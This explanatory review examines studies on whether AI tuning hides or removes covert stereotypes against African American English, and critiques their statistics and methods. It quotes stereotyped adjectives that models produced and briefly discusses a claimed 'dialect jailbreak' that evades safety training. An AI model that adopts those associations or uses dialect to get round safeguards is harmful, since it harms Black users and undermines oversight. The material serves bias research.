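When the prompt named Black people, GPT-3's top adjectives were "aggressive", "loud", "radical", "musical" and "lazy", while GPT-3.5's were "brilliant", "passionate", "musical", "imaginative" and "artistic". The covert adjectives, which the models linked to AAE, stayed negative. GPT-3's were "dirty", "ignorant", "stupid", "loud" and "lazy". GPT-3.5 kept "dirty" and "lazy" but replaced the rest with "aggressive", "rude" and "suspicious".

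The gap between overt and covert favourability therefore more than doubled, from 0.93 to 2.08, entirely because the overt stereotypes improved. This supports the claim in the paper's abstract that human feedback can widen the discrepancy. The paper's discussion goes further, saying that models trained with human feedback show "stronger covert but weaker overt prejudice". The results don't support the claim of stronger covert prejudice, because the rise in covert strength from 0.153 to 0.187 is small enough to be chance (p = 0.3).

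A non-significant result doesn't prove that nothing changed, because the test used only nine values per model, presumably one for each prompt. Given how much those values varied, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 0.03 to a rise of about 0.10. A rise of 0.10 would be large for a model that started at 0.153.

Hofmann and colleagues say that this pair of models isolates the effect of human feedback, but the models differ in other ways too. According to OpenAI's documentation at the time, the company trained the GPT-3.5 series on a blend of text and computer code from before the last quarter of 2021, so the pretraining data were newer and different. OpenAI also used supervised fine-tuning on example answers, so the comparison can't separate its effect from that of preference tuning. The company may also have changed its filters. Newer web text alone probably didn't change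 the overt associations from "aggressive" to "brilliant", so tuning is still the most likely cause of that change. But any of these differences could have produced a small change in the covert stereotypes, or cancelled one out.

### The same model before and after tuning

*Aligning to What?* avoided this problem by tuning its own models. It started with the base version of Meta's Llama 3 8B and used preference data from Anthropic, in which people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful of two answers. It tried DPO, a similar method called ORPO, and RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model, and ran matched guise probing before and after each one.

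Unlike the older models, the untuned Llama 3 linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits to AAE, and neutral traits to SAE. None of the three methods changed this pattern much, and neither did training for three times as long or switching to other preference data. Mistral 7B started with a different pattern and also kept it. Tuning changed the overt stereotypes more.

For RLOO, the researchers used OffsetBias, one of the reward models that gave lower scores to AAE in tests by Mire and colleagues. The covert pattern stayed much the same, so a score penalty in a reward model doesn't necessarily become a stereotype about the speaker. But the answers OffsetBias scored were presumably almost all in SAE, so the penalty would have had little chance to have any effect.

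The evidence that covert stereotypes barely changed comes from curves fitted to the traits' favourability. These curves can keep their shape while individual traits change places, as they did between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The paper also reports how much the changes varied between traits, but it calls this figure a standard deviation in one place and a variance in another. If it is a variance, the changes after DPO typically differed from the average change by almost 0.18, which is about as large as GPT-3.5's stereotype strength.

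The researchers could do only limited training, with LoRA, so they also tested Llama 3 Instruct, which Meta had tuned much more extensively. It had perhaps the flattest curve for tweets with matched meanings, and nearly all the traits were slightly more associated with SAE. The researchers conclude that Meta's tuning reduced some biases but introduced new ones. However, a flat curve means that the model treats good and bad traits alike. A more encouraging explanation is that the model may just be less likely to use any of the listed adjectives, good or bad, after an AAE tweet. Heavy tuning may therefore have removed some of the covert stereotype, which would make the paper's overall conclusion too pessimistic.

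The paper also reports that SFT "calcifies" bias. When the researchers put Llama 3 through SFT on 100,000 example answers before DPO, its trait scores shifted by an average of 0.053 instead of 0.175. But a model that already answers like an assistant may change less during DPO in every respect, not just in its response to dialect, and the researchers didn't test this.

They also had GPT-3.5 translate 74,806 items of the preference data into AAE and trained Llama 3 on the translations. The overall pattern persisted, which isn't very surprising, because a choice between two AAE answers contains no information about the people who write AAE.

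Yahia and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from more than 780 model versions saved during training. Social biases stayed mostly stable after pretraining, and only some types shifted slightly. The researchers also copied internal states between models and found that tuning largely preserved the way different parts of a model contribute to its bias. They conclude that developers need to intervene during pretraining. However, their tests name the groups, so they measure overt bias, which fell sharply between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The results may differ because OpenAI's tuning was more thorough, or because comparing the probabilities of two ready-made sentences reveals biases that don't show up when a model chooses its own adjectives.

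### Does SFT widen the comprehension gap?

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, tested open models at each stage of tuning, but did not test AAE. They used transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word without using certain words and the other tries to guess it. The players were from the US, India and Nigeria. The models read each conversation up to just before the correct guess and had to name the word.

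Before tuning, accuracy differed between the three varieties by about one percentage point. After tuning, it differed by up to 17.1 points. Most of this gap appeared during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), judging by the accuracy gains of two models built from Mistral 7B.

| Model after SFT | Gain in US English | Gain in Nigerian English | Gain in Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | 29.3 points | 20.3 points | 15.2 points |
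| OpenChat 3.5 | 36.3 points | 27.9 points | 20.3 points |

Preference tuning had much smaller effects. Zephyr did significantly better on US English than Mistral SFT, the model it was built from. Starling, which was built from OpenChat, showed no significant change. Both were tuned on preferences from GPT-4, not people. Llama 2 Chat was the only model in the study tuned on human preferences, but Meta never released its SFT version, so the effects of preference tuning can't be separated from those of SFT.

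SFT may have exposed the gap more than it created it. The base models guessed only about 5% to 8% of the words, so they had little room to do worse on one variety than on another. Once SFT had taught the models how to play, a difference from pretraining could appear. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang found such a difference for AAE before tuning. Giving base models a few solved examples of the game would help settle the question. The transcripts also record different games in each country, so some may have been harder.

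The choice of example answers probably matters. Ryan and colleagues found that about 13% of the SFT data for the model Tülu 2 wasn't in English, although its developers had meant to train it on English. Tülu 2 improved on reading tests in most of the nine languages tested. Zephyr's SFT data were 99.9% English, and it got significantly worse on one of those tests in six of the languages. If dialects behave like languages here, adding AAE to the example answers could help, but we can't tell from this study whether they do.

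Ryan and colleagues give another reason not to assume that a biased reward model produces an equally biased chatbot. Starling's reward model scored the US higher than 99.4% of other countries on Reddit questions about countries, but this bias did not seem to carry over to the model its developers tuned with it.

*Monocultural Biases* (2026), a hiring study that tests Olmo 3 at four stages of its development, also suggests that bias changes most during SFT. The base model slightly favoured Black applicants (a coefficient of 0.020). This advantage disappeared after SFT (−0.004), and the coefficient stayed close to zero through preference tuning and the final stage. Age bias got markedly worse during SFT and hardly changed afterwards. The researchers warn against inferring much from a single model, and these results don't involve dialect.

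### Why tuning might hide one bias and increase another

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, propose a mechanism. They wrote 9,232 prompts around the words "black" and "white" and gave them to the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 70B. In explicit prompts, they asked how far the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". In implicit prompts, they only asked the model to pair up the words. Other prompts used pleasant and unpleasant traits, or words about guilt and innocence.

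Tuning reduced the rate of biased answers to explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%. On implicit prompts, where pairing the words at random would give about 50%, the rate rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. The proposed explanation is that the tuned model treats "black" and "white" as colours unless the prompt is clearly about race, so its training to avoid racist answers has no effect. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced those words, the tuned model's rate on implicit prompts was 38.5%. When the prompt said that the words were colours, the rate was 93.6%, almost the same as without that statement.

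The researchers then looked inside the smaller Llama 3 8B, using activation patching. They asked the model whether a masked word referred to race or colour. While it processed the question, they replaced its internal state at the masked word with the state it had produced for "black" or "white" in a pairing task. They measured how this changed the probability of each answer, averaged over the model's layers, and took the difference:

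$$r_{\text{blind}} = \Delta P_{\text{colour}} - \Delta P_{\text{race}}$$

A positive score means that the copied state pushed the answer towards colour. The tuned model scored 0.188. The base model scored −0.022, so it represented both meanings about equally. The tuned model scored 0.189 when the pairing task mentioned colours and −0.345 when the task used names.

To test whether this causes the biased pairings, the researchers recorded the tuned model's internal states for the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them while the model paired the words. The rate of biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Changing the early layers reduced the bias most, and changing only those after layer 18 had almost no effect. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning the model on 431 examples in which an ambiguous question about "black" and "white" received an answer about race reduced the rate to 42.4%.

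These interventions are good evidence that how a model interprets the words affects its answers. It is less clear that tuning increased a *racial* bias. A model that treats "black" as a colour may pair it with "revolver" because many guns are black, or with "guilty" because darkness symbolises evil in English. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if it can plausibly be interpreted as racial. This is a reasonable way to judge the output, but it doesn't show that the model links Black people with guns more strongly than before. When the prompts used names, which clearly refer to people, the tuned model was below 50%.

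Random answers could also produce the base model's 49.6% on explicit prompts, and base models often follow instructions badly, so part of the change could just be that the tuned model answers more consistently. The fine-tuning experiment is similarly ambiguous, because its example answers discuss unfair treatment at work and may have taught the model to talk about racial inequality as well as to recognise race. Some of the fine-tuned versions avoided giving a clear answer to about 17% of the explicit prompts, compared with 0.7% before.

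### Does this explanation apply to dialect?

It could explain why covert stereotypes survive tuning, but not where they come from. GPT-3 and the other untuned models already had them, and in this experiment the untuned model represented race more readily than the tuned one.

Dialect also differs as a cue from the word "Black", which has two common meanings. A sentence like "she be telling people she eight" has no second meaning that would lead a model away from race. The explanation would apply only if a tuned model recognised AAE without connecting it to Black people, so that its training against racist answers had no effect. Yang's tests showed that models do recognise the dialect, but it is unknown whether race is part of what they represent.

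The steering experiment in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* doesn't answer this either, because it didn't measure how the models would describe the writer. Pushing a model's internal state towards AAE might strengthen its stereotypes. A better test would insert the internal states for race while the model processes an AAE tweet, then run matched guise probing. If the explanation is right, words like "lazy" should become less likely in the tuned model, with less change in the base model.

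### Stating an identity compared with writing in a dialect

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tested whether tuned models react to what users say about themselves or to how they write. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts the user stated an identity, as in "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". In others, the user stated no identity but wrote the instruction in AAE or Singapore English (Singlish).

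Qwen never refused. Gemma rarely refused outright, but it often evaded the task, for example by asking for the full prompt.

| Prompt | Evasive answers from Gemma |
|---|---|
| SAE, user says he is Black | 630 |
| AAE, no profile | 116 |
| SAE, no profile | 95 |
| Singlish, no profile | 16 |

Haq and Saldías call the low numbers of evasive answers for AAE and Singlish a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets around the model's safety training. Their own control condition contradicts this for AAE, because Gemma evaded slightly more of the AAE prompts than of the SAE prompts without a profile. Stating a profile increased the evasions. Users who said they were white or Singaporean received a total of 848 evasive answers, so any profile seems to have increased evasions, though saying "Black" increased them most. The profiles also mentioned a job, which the AAE instruction did not.

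The researchers also report that answers to AAE prompts were more negative in tone, but the difference from the white-user condition was only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. All the AAE prompts used the same instruction, which the researchers drafted with a language model's help. It began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", and the results may not apply to AAE in general.

The study's results are consistent with tuned models responding more to words for racial groups than to dialect. But it included no base models, so it can't show that tuning is the cause.

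### What happens when models compare the two dialects directly?

Kondapally and colleagues found a wider dialect gap in three tuned models when an AAE tweet and its SAE translation appeared in the same prompt. The table gives some of the average scores from those prompts, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Trait | DeepSeek-V3, SAE / AAE | GPT-4o-mini, SAE / AAE | Llama 3.1 8B, SAE / AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
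| Intelligence | 2.89 / 2.30 | 3.13 / 2.82 | 3.01 / 2.61 |
| Articulation | 3.31 / 1.83 | 3.51 / 2.87 | 3.84 / 3.03 |
| Laziness | 2.12 / 3.02 | 1.76 / 2.14 | 1.43 / 1.72 |
| Aggression | 1.96 / 2.47 | 1.20 / 2.28 | 2.39 / 2.73 |
| Determination | 3.03 / 3.00 | 3.48 / 3.20 | 3.01 / 2.79 |

DeepSeek-V3 changed the most, with effect sizes on average 52% larger than when it rated each tweet alone. This matters because an employer who uses a model to rank applicants is asking it to compare them. But the side-by-side format may also create some of the difference. The two tweets say the same thing, so a model that has to score both on 12 traits has little except the wording to distinguish them.

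Naming the dialects in the prompt did not consistently reduce the bias. In side-by-side prompts, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini showed larger differences when the prompt labelled each tweet as SAE or AAE. The labelled prompt puts the SAE tweet first, so a tendency to favour the first text could have contributed. When the models rated tweets one at a time, the differences were smaller with labels for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama, but not for GPT-4o-mini.

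Kondapally and colleagues say that this finding contradicts the assumption that tuning reduces overt bias. The finding doesn't contradict the result for GPT-3.5, because naming a dialect in a prompt doesn't name a race, and the study didn't compare models before and after tuning. It does count against a simple extension of the mechanism in *Aligned but Blind*. If an explicit cue were enough to make tuned models suppress their bias against AAE, naming the dialect should have reduced that bias, unless a dialect's name is too weak a cue for race.

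### Can fine-tuning remove the difference?

Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias with counterfactual fairness fine-tuning, which teaches a model to give the same output when only an irrelevant feature of the input changes. They recorded the scores that Llama 3.1 8B gave to each SAE tweet, then used LoRA to train it to give the same scores to both that tweet and its African American English version.

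When the fine-tuned model rated tweets one at a time, the difference between dialects shrank for half of the 12 traits, including laziness and incoherence, but grew for others, including aggression and rudeness. In side-by-side prompts, it shrank for four traits and grew for eight. The paper states in its introduction that fine-tuning reduced the bias for intelligence and articulation, but reports in its results section that the differences for both increased.

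Refusals make the scores before and after fine-tuning even harder to compare. Given tweets one at a time, Llama refused to rate 42% of the AAE tweets and 39% of the SAE tweets before fine-tuning, but only about 5% and 3% afterwards. The two sets of scores therefore cover different tweets, and the ones it originally refused to rate may well have been the most offensive.

If the bias arose only when the model turned its assessment of a tweet into a number, training it on the numbers should have worked in both formats. The uneven results suggest that fine-tuning changed its answers to one type of prompt more than the associations behind them. The researchers warn that matching the scores may produce only "superficial alignment". This is weak evidence about where the bias is located, though, because it comes from one small model and about 1,600 training pairs, and a training run that hadn't worked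 well could produce the same results. Testing whether the fine-tuned model also changed on a task it wasn't trained on, such as matching the writers of tweets to jobs, would be more informative.

An alternative that took less compute was to tell the model not to let dialect influence its scores. This reduced the differences for some traits, sometimes by more than fine-tuning did. But the results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt and varied from run to run.

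### Testing every stage, and current commercial models

Running matched guise probing on one model after each training stage would separate the effects of SFT and preference tuning. The released versions of Olmo 3 make this possible, and the hiring study has already used four of them, but no one seems to have published dialect results for the full sequence. The test should include random spelling errors and other dialects as controls, because tuning might make a model less likely to describe the writer of any informal text.

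Current commercial models are harder to test. The original method needs the probability of every adjective, and OpenAI's interface already withheld many of those for GPT-4. Researchers can ask for ratings instead, as Kondapally and colleagues did with GPT-4o-mini, but tuning is most likely to change visible answers like these. Developers also rarely release the base versions of their commercial models, so if outside researchers found a covert stereotype in a chatbot, they would find it difficult to tell whether tuning had introduced it or the base model already had it.
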